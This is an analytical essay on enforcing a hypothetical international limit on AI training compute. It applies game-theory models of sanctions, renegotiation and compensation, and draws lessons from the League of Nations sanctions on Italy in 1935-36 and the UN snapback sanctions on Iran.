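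The bond would have to be much larger if the defector used threats or offers to keep members out. With a bond of 8, A is only 1 better off joining than staying out, so a modest threat or a slightly favourable trade deal would change its mind. Keeping A out saves the defector 50, so it should be willing to offer up to that much. A's bond would have to exceed 57 to outweigh such an offer, which is nearly four times what the sanctions would cost A. Few governments would sign on those terms. D and E are vulnerable too, although they need no penalty when the defector doesn't interfere. Without a bond, an offer of a little over 5 would keep D out, and the defector would save 10 by making it. The reader who warned that a superpower could pick off early members of the middle-powers coalition was describing this problem.

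In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) uses a model of climate policy to argue for penalising states that never join. In its simplest version, ten equal countries that each pursue their own interests set a carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. With countries of realistic sizes, the price is about 12% of that level. Voluntary coalitions help only slightly. They stop growing at two or three members, because each newcomer raises the effort expected of everyone, which makes leaving more tempting. But a uniform tariff on imports from non-members attracts many participants even when it is fairly low, at least for carbon prices up to $50 a ton.

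Nordhaus assumes that governments maximise national economic welfare, which leaves out ideology and error. A successful club must also be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to its members. An import tariff may meet that condition, but a ban on chip exports does not, because the exporters lose revenue. The climate club is therefore a better model for restricting purchases of AI services from a non-member than for refusing to sell it chips.

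### When everyone would rather forgive

Even if the five members decided as a single body, so that free-riding was not a problem, they would have reason to forgive a breach. They lose 42 and gain 40 by punishing jointly, so forgiving would leave them 2 better off. The defector would benefit even more, because it would avoid losing 120. Replacing an agreed punishment with something all the parties prefer at that point is called renegotiation.

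Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, examined how this possibility affects threats between two players who face the same choice again and again. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A standard result is that patient players can keep each other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after any breach. Farrell and Maskin objected that carrying out this threat also hurts the innocent player. If one player cheats once, the other can propose that they overlook it and continue cooperating, and both would do better by agreeing than by carrying out the threat.

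They call an arrangement "weakly renegotiation-proof" if none of the situations it provides for is worse for both players than another. In practice, the punisher has to do at least as well during the punishment as in normal times. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cheat can achieve this by cooperating for a while, as penance, while the other player takes advantage.

Applying this penance literally would be dangerous in a compute agreement, because the injured state would be allowed to train above the threshold while the defector held back. Members would need a penalty that rewarded them in some other way, such as a fine or forfeited chips. If the defector had left a deposit worth 10 for the others to share after a breach, the group would gain 50 and lose 42 by punishing jointly, so it would no longer prefer to forgive.

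The members might still prefer to settle. In the original example, punishment leaves the defector 120 worse off and the members a net 2 worse off, so both sides would gain from settling for any payment below 120. If they split the saving equally, the defector pays 59. A defector that foresees this expects to lose only about 53 (0.9 × 59), so the breach is still worthwhile. A government that negotiated the payment down to 59 would probably call it a diplomatic success, but the members would have to hold out for at least 112 to deter the breach.

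The theory is more encouraging for two parties than for many. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that two sufficiently patient players can generally reach an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof outcome. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. But Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that self-enforcing treaties, which members keep without any outside authority, may be unable to sustain full cooperation among three or more parties. Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. A pact between the United States and China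 therefore has better prospects in this respect than a coalition of thirty middle powers, though each superpower would bear the whole burden of punishing the other.

So far the example has treated the breach as a single event. Suppose punishment also discourages later defectors, and each unit of harm inflicted today is worth 0.05 to every member. Full sanctions then bring each member another 6, so the group gains 70 at a cost of 42 and no longer wants to forgive. But A's own 50 units of harm bring A only 2.5 more, which raises its gain from joining to 10.5, still well below its cost of 15. B would gain 9.5 at a cost of 10, and C would gain 9 at a cost of 12, so they stay out as well.

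A promise is most useful in this second situation, where the members want the penalty as a group but several would individually avoid imposing it. Each member then has a reason to hold the others to their word. A promise is much less reliable when the whole group would rather forgive the breach, because the members can release one another from the promise.

### The price of a promise

Promised sanctions also have costs that optional ones mostly avoid. If inspectors wrongly accuse a state that has complied, the five members pay 42 and the innocent state loses 120. Mistakes of this kind weaken deterrence as well, because a state that may suffer sanctions anyway has less to lose by cheating. If the inspectors accuse a compliant state with probability *f*, cheating adds only

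120 × (0.9 − *f*)

to the penalty it expects. That figure falls below 100 once *f* exceeds about 0.067. An inspectorate that catches 90% of real breaches would therefore fail to deter if it also accused seven compliant states in every hundred.

A defector can also retaliate. If each member loses another 4 from retaliation, the total loss from punishment rises from 42 to 62, and the penalty needed to keep A in the coalition rises from 7 to 11. The dispute may also escalate. Fearon's 1997 article found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by accepting a loss up front to send a signal, but that tying their hands also carries a higher risk of war.

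A binding promise may do the most harm before the agreement exists, by leading states to refuse to sign or insist on weak rules. If A will not accept a binding promise, the other four can threaten an expected loss of only 0.9 × 70 = 63. That would stop a breach worth 60 but not one worth 100. B and C would be bound to impose sanctions at a loss to themselves, without preventing the breach they feared most. The negotiators could keep A by making sanctions optional, but the expected loss would then again be 18.

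They could also loosen the rules until breaking them was hardly worthwhile. If a breach were worth only 15, the voluntary sanctions of D and E would be enough to ensure full compliance, but the agreement would change very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspect that many treaties work this way. They were answering scholars who had observed that states usually keep their agreements without any threat of punishment, and who blamed most breaches on unclear texts or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to praising a school orchestra for playing few wrong notes after cutting its rehearsals, without noticing that it has switched to easier music. One of their examples is SALT II, the 1979 arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which allowed the total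 number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

Downs and colleagues model two countries with tariffs of 100%. Each country can support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% just by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. At an interest rate of 5%, no threat can support a cut of more than about 37%, even if the punishment lasts forever. Downs and colleagues admit that some later arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, but they doubt that these cuts were as deep as they looked, since the Soviet system was collapsing at the time.

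A strict compute limit is a deep agreement in this sense. It asks leading developers to give up something they badly want, so it needs heavy penalties, which are the hardest to make credible. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good. In the example, if a state expected superintelligence to be worth 200 rather than 100, all five members together could not deter it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that adding penalties to a treaty may also lead its parties to weaken the obligations so that nobody ever has to impose the penalties.

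A state can also avoid a penalty for cheating by leaving the agreement or never joining it, so Barrett treats participation as harder to enforce than compliance. If members can credibly punish a state for staying outside and ignoring the limit altogether, they can also deter smaller breaches by a fellow member. The middle-powers proposal follows this logic by applying its red lines to non-members.

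Strong enforcement can delay an agreement too. In Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then decide, repeatedly, whether to keep it. States that care about the future are easier to hold to a deal, because they have more to lose when cooperation ends. But the terms of a lasting deal also matter more, so each state holds out longer for the version it prefers. If neither gives way at once, the average delay is

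(*x* − *y*) ÷ (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *x* − *y* is the advantage of the better deal over the worse one, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses every year without a deal, and *r* is the rate at which both discount the future. With an advantage of 0.4, annual losses of 0.2 each and a discount rate of 10%, the states take four years on average. If they care more about the future and discount it at 5%, they take eight. At the recent pace of growth, the compute used in frontier training would increase 256-fold in four years, so the deal they finally reached might no longer fit the technology.

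Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, since the state with the worse terms gains more by reneging. The temptation is smaller if that state would suffer badly without cooperation. A chip exporter that bears most of the losses from sanctions has bad terms, and it will keep to the deal only if it is very afraid of an AI race. The model assumes two states that know each other's interests and respond to any breach by ending cooperation permanently. Bargaining could well take longer with more states, or with uncertainty about what each would accept.

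### Compensating the exposed

Members could pay A, B and C to take part instead of penalising them for staying out. The payments would have to exceed 7, 2 and 4 respectively, or 13 in total. D and E together gain only 11 from joining, so handing over all of it would still leave them 2 short. This shortfall equals the group's loss from punishing. The rest must come from outside the five or from a fund they fill before any breach.

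If the threat deters the defector, no one has to pay compensation or penalties for absence, but the two have opposite effects on who signs. An exposed country is more likely to accept a duty to sanction if it knows that others will cover its losses, and less likely if it knows that it will be fined for hesitating. Compensation is more expensive once sanctions begin, since the group has to raise 13 each time, while a penalty costs nothing if it brings everyone in. Compensation also gives A a reason to exaggerate its losses, and the promise to pay it is itself time-inconsistent, because D and E will be tempted to keep their money once A has cancelled its exports. A fund filled in advance removes that temptation.

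A carve-out costs less than compensation, but it weakens the sanctions, whereas compensation leaves the full penalty in place. In the example, the members can together inflict 120 of harm, and they need at least 112. If A kept enough trade to reduce its share from 50 to 40, the expected loss would fall to 99 and the breach would be profitable.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, combined payments with a threat. Rich countries covered poorer countries' costs of complying, and had put $2.27 billion into a common fund by July 2007. The treaty also banned trade in the controlled substances between members and countries outside it. Barrett argues that payments alone achieve little, because the parties then need a way to make the payers pay, but that the payments made the trade ban fairer to poor countries. Barrett adds that the ban was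 credible because it also protected the members, whose production would otherwise have moved abroad. The threat was enough, and members never had to carry it out.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases let members suspend a country that exceeded its emissions limit from the market in emission permits. This penalty would have divided the members. Barrett points out that excluding a large seller would raise the permit price and hurt buyers, while excluding a large buyer would lower it and hurt the other sellers. A ban on chip sales to a defector would divide a compute coalition in much the same way. Exporters would lose a customer, while countries that compete with the defector for scarce chips might find them cheaper and easier to get. Because some members would gain, they could compensate those that lose, and an agreement could set the payments in advance.

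### Where discretion does better

If joining the sanctions brought each member 16 instead of 8, all five would take part without any promise. A binding duty would then add little except the risk of punishing an innocent state. Members are most likely to take part without a promise when the breach threatens each of them directly, or when the penalty benefits those who impose it.

Barrett describes a trade dispute in which sanctions were optional. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules. The ruling allowed the European Union to retaliate but did not require it to. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to start less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs just before the European ones took effect. The EU was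 strong enough to act alone, and it wanted to. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may not require perfectly coordinated action by every member. But Barrett warns that trade is easier to police than a global problem such as climate change, because the injured trading partner can retaliate on its own behalf. The dangers of a forbidden training run are spread across countries, more like those of climate change than the harm from a tariff.

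Discretion also helps when a breach develops gradually. Delaney observes that a developer could add chips and lengthen its training runs in small steps, so that no single step clearly calls for a response. Members that are free to choose can respond to the pattern before the developer crosses a fixed trigger. But if they always drop the sanctions in exchange for an early shutdown, a state can begin a forbidden run knowing that at worst it will have to stop. An agreement could limit this problem by promising a smaller fixed penalty for a state that shuts its project down within a few days.

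The choice also depends on how much harm a breach would do. Suppose that over ten years, promised sanctions prevent one breach but lead members to punish innocent states twice, while optional sanctions prevent no breaches and lead to no mistakes. The total harm to the punishing members and the innocent states from the two mistakes is 2 × (42 + 120) = 324. If the breach would have done the members 300 in harm, optional sanctions are slightly better. If it would have done 3,000, the promise is worth making even with ten times as many mistaken punishments as breaches prevented. Two governments could agree on every probability in this example and still disagree about whether to promise sanctions, because one expects a forbidden model to cause a catastrophe and the other expects only a commercial nuisance.

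## League of Nations sanctions on Italy, 1935-1936

Article 16 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, was the strongest promise of joint sanctions before the Second World War. The middle-powers proposal for AI would revive much of its design. League members imposed the article's economic sanctions only once, against Italy, and they had already weakened the article by then. More than forty governments cut trade with Italy, but it conquered Ethiopia within seven months.

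### Article 16 and the 1921 resolutions

Article 16 applied to any member that went to war without first taking its dispute to arbitrators, a court or the League's Council and waiting three months after their decision. Such a state was automatically deemed to have committed an act of war against every other member. The others promised to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately and to stop its dealings with non-members, which could have meant turning back American ships. They made no comparable promise to fight, since the Council could only recommend what forces each should contribute.

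The Covenant therefore fixed both the penalty and the duty to impose it, but Article 16 named no body to decide whether a breach had occurred. In 1921 the League's Assembly of all members adopted nineteen resolutions on how to apply the article. *Economic Sanctions*, a 1935 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reprints them. The fourth let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. A government that found a breach still had to impose the penalty, but one that wanted to keep trading could decline to find one.

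Other resolutions replaced the immediate and total ban with more gradual sanctions. The Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan, and members could begin with mild measures and tighten them later. Some states could postpone their part if this helped the common plan or spared exposed members heavy losses. The Assembly meant the resolutions as guidance until members ratified formal amendments to the Covenant, but the resolutions still governed sanctions in 1935.

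### From invasion to embargo

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, on 3 October 1935. Four days later, every Council member except Italy agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The Assembly took up the finding on 9 October. Its president treated silence as agreement instead of holding a vote, so governments that disagreed had to say so in public. Only Austria, Hungary, Albania and Italy did, according to the minutes in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs. This method produced nearly universal agreement within days, even though the 1921 resolutions left each member to judge for itself whether a breach had occurred.

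Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, protested that silent or absent delegates had not agreed to anything. He also asked why the League had recognised breaches in the wars between Japan and China and between Bolivia and Paraguay without discussing sanctions. Bolivia's delegate made a similar complaint. Members' inaction in those wars had given Italy good reason to doubt their promise. In the numerical example above, a one-in-ten doubt was enough to undo deterrence.

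A coordination committee, with a delegate from every member except Italy and Ethiopia, then drew up five proposals. Each government had to put them into effect under its own law. The table shows how many had done so by the end of January 1936.

| Proposal | Adopted in 1935 | Governments accepting | Governments reporting it in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on arms sales to Italy | 11 October | 52 | 50 |
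| Ban on loans and credit | 14 October | 52 | 48 |
| Ban on imports from Italy | 19 October | 50 | 44 |
| Ban on selected exports to Italy | 19 October | 51 | 47 |
| Mutual support for members that lost trade | 19 October | 46 | Not counted |

The trade bans began on 18 November 1935, 46 days after the invasion. Part of the delay was avoidable. The League had urged governments in its 1921 resolutions to pass the necessary laws in advance, but Argentina, Nicaragua and Uruguay still had sanctions bills before their parliaments at the end of January 1936.

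The import ban was meant to deprive Italy of the foreign currency it needed to pay for the war. It applied even to goods under existing contracts. The list of banned exports, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, covered transport animals, rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, tin, nickel and several other metals. It left out oil, coal, steel, copper and cotton.

Spain's delegate objected that the sanctions stopped Spanish mines from selling iron ore to Italy, while any country could still sell Italy finished steel. The French delegate answered that League members did not control enough of the world's steel, oil or copper for a ban to work, and that Italy would at least pay more for steel than for ore.

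### The oil embargo that never came

On 2 November Canada's delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the list. A smaller steering group, the Committee of Eighteen, agreed four days later, but only "as soon as the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised", and it set no date. Belgium's delegate had warned that Italy would use the interval to build up stocks while it still had foreign currency. A compute coalition that openly debated a chip ban for months would likewise give a defector time to stockpile chips.

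On 2 December Canada's government announced that Riddell's oil proposal had been his personal opinion and that Canada would not take the initiative on oil. The British and French foreign ministries did not want an oil embargo either, and they sought a peace settlement that would make one unnecessary, according to *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*.

The result was the Hoare-Laval plan, named after the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval. Ethiopia would give Italy eastern Tigre in the north, land bordering Italian Somaliland, and exclusive economic rights across a large zone in the south. In return, Ethiopia would get a port on the Red Sea. In the earlier example, the members were tempted to excuse a defector in exchange for a reduced payment. Britain and France went further by proposing that Ethiopia,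 the victim, give land and economic rights to Italy, the defector.

The French press published the terms almost at once, and the outcry forced Hoare to resign. *Oil Embargo*, a December report in Papers Past, records that the Committee of Eighteen postponed the question of oil until the new year. On 22 January the committee asked experts whether an embargo would work. They reported on 12 February that Italy had used about 3.5 million tons of oil in 1935 and held enough for two and a half to three months, with another half-month's supply at sea. If every supplier took part, an embargo would become fully effective in three to three and a half months. If League members acted alone, it would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy.

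The months of discussion had used up most of the time in which an embargo could have affected the war. If all suppliers had stopped deliveries on 18 November, when the other trade bans began, and Italy's stocks had lasted as long as the experts later estimated, Italy would have run short between mid-February and early March. If suppliers had stopped on the day the experts reported, it would have run short between about 12 and 27 May. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May.

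The committee had still not decided by April. When Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, was asked about oil in the British Parliament on 6 April, he referred to the work of another League committee (Hansard, 1936). The League lifted all its sanctions on 15 July, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*.

### Exposed members and mutual support

The members that refused to take part were mostly those with close ties to Italy. Hungary told the Assembly that it had balanced its finances largely through exports to Italy and that losing this market would completely upset that balance. Austria also feared for its economy, but it first thanked Italy for helping to protect Austrian independence. Albania cited both its trade with Italy and a treaty of alliance. Paraguay, which had announced its withdrawal from the League during its war with Bolivia, applied none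 of the measures.

Switzerland accepted the finding of breach but said its neutrality limited what it could do. It stopped arms sales, loans and the listed exports, but did not adopt the import ban. Yugoslavia obtained an exemption for about 1,600 wagons a year of lignite, a low-grade coal that households near the border burned for heating. These exemptions were small, and most members carried out the measures they had accepted. The larger weakness was that the agreed measures did not cut off Italy's fuel.

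The third paragraph of Article 16 had always committed members to support one another so as to "minimise the loss and inconvenience" of sanctions, and to resist together if the offending state retaliated against one of them. It did not specify amounts or a procedure. The coordination committee set out a procedure on 19 October, ten days after Austria and Hungary had refused to join the sanctions.

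Under this scheme, members would try to replace imports from Italy with goods from one another. A country that had lost sales could ask the others to negotiate larger purchases of its products, and third countries were not to demand the same trade concessions for themselves. For example, Yugoslavia could ask Britain to buy more of the goods Yugoslavia had been selling to Italy. But Britain only had to be willing to negotiate, and Yugoslavia had no common fund to claim from.

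The committee also considered penalties for states that did not join the sanctions. Eden supported a plan for members to buy less from non-League states that profited from the sanctions, but the committee dropped it, according to *Embargo on Key Products to Italy*, an October 1935 report in Papers Past. Romania's Nicolae Titulescu wanted to penalise Austria and Hungary. The committee instead adopted a report that forbade them to profiteer, but it had no obvious way to enforce the ban.

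It is hard to show that mutual support achieved much. By the end of January, 46 governments had accepted it, and South Africa had promised not to grant new tariff concessions to League members that stayed out of the sanctions. The experts who reviewed the sanctions counted such replies but gave no figures for trade that members had redirected to one another. Even a generous fund might not have brought in Austria or Albania, because both depended on Italy for protection as well as trade. A compute agreement could face the same difficulty if it asked Japan or South Korea to join sanctions on the United States.

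### Why the sanctions failed

Weak wording partly explains why the sanctions left out oil. Article 16, read literally, would have cut off Italy's oil on the first day, but the 1921 resolutions allowed members to keep supplying it throughout the war without breaking their commitments. Stricter wording, however, would not have changed what Britain and France wanted. In a dissertation on British policy, Smith concludes that the League would probably not have imposed sanctions at all without British leadership, and that Britain ruled out any step likely to lead to fighting with Italy in the Mediterranean. If total sanctions had been the only choice, Britain might well have declined to find that Italy had breached the Covenant.

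Fear of losing Italy to Germany also weakened the sanctions. According to Brandon University's *Collective failure*, a summary of research on the sanctions, France preferred to keep its informal military alliance with Italy, and League members worried that an oil embargo might provoke an Italian attack. Laval told the Assembly that France would meet its obligations, but that friendship with Italy also imposed a duty. France largely lost that friendship anyway, and in October 1936 Italy and Germany signed a protocol of cooperation. The two had begun to draw closer earlier that year, and sanctions were only one of the reasons. But by imposing only partial sanctions, Britain and France had angered Italy without saving Ethiopia.

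Great powers outside the League limited what its members' sanctions could achieve. Germany had left and could keep supplying Italy with coal. The United States, which produced most of the world's oil, had never joined. Roosevelt sought the power to impose an oil embargo, but the Senate refused, according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*. American companies increased their oil shipments to Italy fivefold, according to Brandon University.

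That increase sounds decisive, but it started from a low base. The League's experts put the American share of Italy's oil at 6.6% in 1931-34, when Italy was buying around 2.5 million tons a year. Five times that amount is

5 × 0.066 × 2.5 million ≈ 0.8 million tons,

or roughly a quarter of what Italy used in 1935. League members and their territories still had most of the supply in their hands. The trouble was that American companies had enough spare oil to replace it. The experts thought an embargo would work if the United States merely held its sales to their level before 1935, so a single non-member could decide the outcome without joining the sanctions.

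*The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (Ristuccia, 2006) uses industrial data to estimate the effects of wider sanctions. It finds that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept delivering coal, but was vulnerable to an oil embargo that included residual oils, which the chemical industry needed. An article in the New Statesman is more doubtful about an oil embargo, because American companies could have supplied Italy even if the League had imposed one. The two are compatible if Ristuccia's finding is about how badly Italy needed oil and the New Statesman's objection is about who would have sold it.

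A compute coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would be in a stronger position than the League was on oil. The United States, which was not a League member, had plenty of spare oil, but no country outside such a coalition has spare lithography machines of the kind ASML makes. With rented chips, the coalition would face a problem closer to the League's, since any non-member with large data centres could sell the defector computing time.

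Historians also differ on what defeated the League's plan. Baer (1973), in *Sanctions and Security*, writes that members thought limited economic and financial sanctions had a fair chance, over time, of upholding the Covenant and pushing Italy to negotiate. Political surprises and the collapse of Ethiopia's army then upset the timetable. Nicholas Mulder puts more weight on what Italy could still buy. According to Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023), Mulder notes that British officials later said Italy had avoided financial disaster because it kept its access to key commodities and won the war before its foreign reserves ran out. Providence itself attributes the failure to the absence of the United States and the choice to attack Italy's finances instead of its supplies.

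Contemporary figures suggest that the financial plan was reasonable but far too slow. In October 1935 the Financial News, a London newspaper, estimated that countries outside the sanctions could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports. Italy imported all its oil, cotton and rubber and 95% of its coal. But estimates in Papers Past's *Efficacy of Trade Ban* indicated that its gold and foreign credits would last about 15 months. The trade bans had been in force for only five and a half months when Addis Ababa fell. Later results are harder to measure because Italy stopped publishing its trade statistics, and the League had to reconstruct them from the statistics of Italy's trading partners.

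More obedient members would not have solved this problem. Even if they had cut off all Italy's export earnings on 7 October, the day of the Council's finding, Addis Ababa would have fallen seven months later, in less than half the time Italy's reserves were expected to last. To stop the war, the members needed a penalty that worked faster, and oil was the obvious candidate. An oil embargo would have required a decision in November and American restraint in selling oil to Italy, and the members had neither. Lack of time and the absence of the United States therefore explain more of the failure than the wording of Article 16, though the 1921 resolutions made it easier to delay the oil embargo.

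Chips already in a defector's data centres are like Italy's gold and oil stocks. They would keep working through any single training run, so a ban on new chips might deter a government that wanted a series of better models, but not a government that needed only one dangerous model.

### What the UN Charter and NATO changed

The drafters of the United Nations Charter, signed in 1945, no longer let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Security Council decides whether there is a threat to peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 41 it can then order economic penalties, from a partial trade ban to a complete one, and Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. A state in Hungary's position could no longer avoid joining sanctions by disagreeing that a breach had occurred.

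In return, each of the five permanent members got a veto, which it can use to block sanctions on itself or its allies. (Negotiators later found a way to reverse the effect of the veto in Iran's case.) The Council could order every chip supplier to stop selling to a smaller country that broke the agreement, but the United States and China could each veto such an order against itself.

The UN Charter offers exposed countries less than the Covenant did on paper. Article 50 gives any state with special economic problems caused by Security Council measures the right to consult the Council about a solution. It improves on the Covenant by including non-members, but it does not require the Council to pay anyone. Article 49 asks members to help one another carry out the measures, without fixing any amount.

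Article 5 of the 1949 NATO treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, much as the League's Article 16 treated an illegal war, but it leaves each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. American senators would not accept a treaty that could take the United States to war without a decision by Congress. The allies later made the promise more believable by stationing troops in one another's countries and setting up a joint command, so that an attacker would probably have to fight several of them from the first day.

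## The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 the Security Council adopted a rule under which sanctions on Iran could return even if Russia and China opposed them. The rule was part of the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), that Iran had reached with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. If it broke the limits, any one of the other states could restore the UN sanctions through a procedure called the snapback. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

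### How one notice brings the sanctions back

The procedure is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. It has four steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of a problem that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft in the first ten days, the Council's president must do so.
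3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
4. The state that gave notice can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the problem is resolved.

Russia could normally protect Iran by vetoing a resolution that imposed sanctions. Its veto cannot do this under the snapback, because the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France can ensure that the sanctions return by vetoing that resolution. The sanctions also return if it receives fewer than nine of the Council's fifteen votes.

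The snapback therefore lets a single participant decide whether there has been a breach, fixes the penalty in advance and requires every UN member to apply it. But it starts only if a participant gives notice, and none has to, however serious the breach.

A complaining state is also supposed to try the deal's own dispute procedure first. A joint commission of the participants has 15 days to settle the complaint, foreign ministers or an advisory board have another 15, and the commission then has up to five more. With the Council's 30 days, a complaint could lead to sanctions in 65 days. That is fast enough for a uranium stockpile, which usually takes months to build, but the 12-day training run in the earlier example would end before the commission's first 15 days were up.

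### Why the negotiators reversed the veto

Iran would receive most of its sanctions relief early in a deal whose main limits were to last ten years or more. Without the snapback, Western governments would have needed Russia and China to vote for sanctions again if Iran cheated later. Both had supported the original resolutions between 2006 and 2010, but nobody could be sure they would do the same again. According to the UN's summary of 2015, the American delegate, whose government had submitted the text, drew attention to the snapback at the Council meeting that year. *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021), an article in the American Journal of International Law, calls the snapback the primary means of ensuring that Iran complied.

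Several limits probably made the snapback easier for Russia and China to accept. It was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Resolution 2231 also rules out treating the deal as a precedent for any other state. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran, provided the business was consistent with both the deal and the old resolutions. This exemption protected companies that had trusted the deal, but not arms sales that the old resolutions banned. A compute agreement would need to restrict any exemption for existing contracts in a similar way, because a government planning a breach could otherwise order several years' worth of chips in advance.

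Iran declared in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The snapback was therefore much like the threat to end cooperation for good that Farrell and Maskin found hard to believe, because using it risked the whole agreement. This gave the other participants a strong reason to tolerate small breaches, and even some large ones.

### The failed American attempt in 2020

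The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Two years later it tried to extend UN restrictions on arms sales to Iran, which were about to expire. When the Council voted on 14 August 2020, only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in supporting its draft, China and Russia opposed it, and the other eleven members abstained, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a snapback notice.

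The dispute was over whether a state that had left the deal could still use the procedure. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, the American ambassador, Craft (2020), argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and attached no conditions to that status, although the Council could have limited the right to states "currently" taking part. Craft added that the deal was only a political commitment, so leaving it could not cancel a right that a binding resolution had created.

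France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that the United States had stopped being a participant when it withdrew, and that its notice was therefore "incapable of having legal effect" (UK government's *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (2020)). Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote to oppose the American move. President Trump's withdrawal order made Craft's case harder to argue because it had a section titled "Ending United States Participation in the JCPOA".

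The Council's president, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, said members disagreed too much for the presidency to act, and the Council did not vote on continuing the relief. If the American notice was valid, the sanctions should have returned after 30 days without a vote. Washington announced that they had, and it threatened to penalise countries that did not enforce them, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited uncertainty about the sanctions' status and took no steps to restore them. An EU law forbade European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran, so they faced contradictory demands. In February 2021, under President Biden, the US Mission to the UN withdrew the notice.

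Craft's reading of the text was reasonable, but almost no other government accepted it. The negotiators had specified the hour at which sanctions would return, but not whether a state that had left the deal could still trigger them. A compute agreement could avoid this dispute with one sentence saying whether former members can trigger sanctions.

### The European notice in 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. France, Germany and the United Kingdom's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) recounts that the three governments started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, held years of talks, and in July 2025 offered to postpone the snapback's expiry on certain conditions. Iran did not accept. On 28 August 2025 the three governments notified the Council, each "acting individually" (France, Germany and the United Kingdom (2025)), presumably so that if one state's notice proved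 invalid, the other two would still stand.

They said their main reason was a stockpile of highly enriched uranium with no civilian justification. The German Federal Foreign Office put it at more than nine "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one nuclear weapon, and said international inspectors could not account for it.

The snapback's approaching expiry also made the three governments use it, after six years of serious breaches. They gave notice 51 days before it was due to lapse, and the procedure took 30 days, so they could have waited only about three weeks longer.

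South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required draft. On 19 September four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to continue the relief, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the UN's record of the meeting. A week later a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the relief failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so official documents give both dates.

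Reversing the vote clearly changed the outcome. Nine votes are the minimum needed to adopt an ordinary resolution, so a proposal for new sanctions might have won enough votes, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

The restored measures include an arms embargo, bans on enriching uranium and working on missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, asset freezes, travel bans, and restrictions on trade in nuclear and missile technology (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*). States may also seize banned cargo.

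China, Iran and Russia rejected the snapback. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, their ambassadors, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025), argued that the three European states had no right to use it because they had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. In the ambassadors' view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the Council's authority over the issue. France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that they had followed every step and that the completed snapback had cancelled the expiry date.

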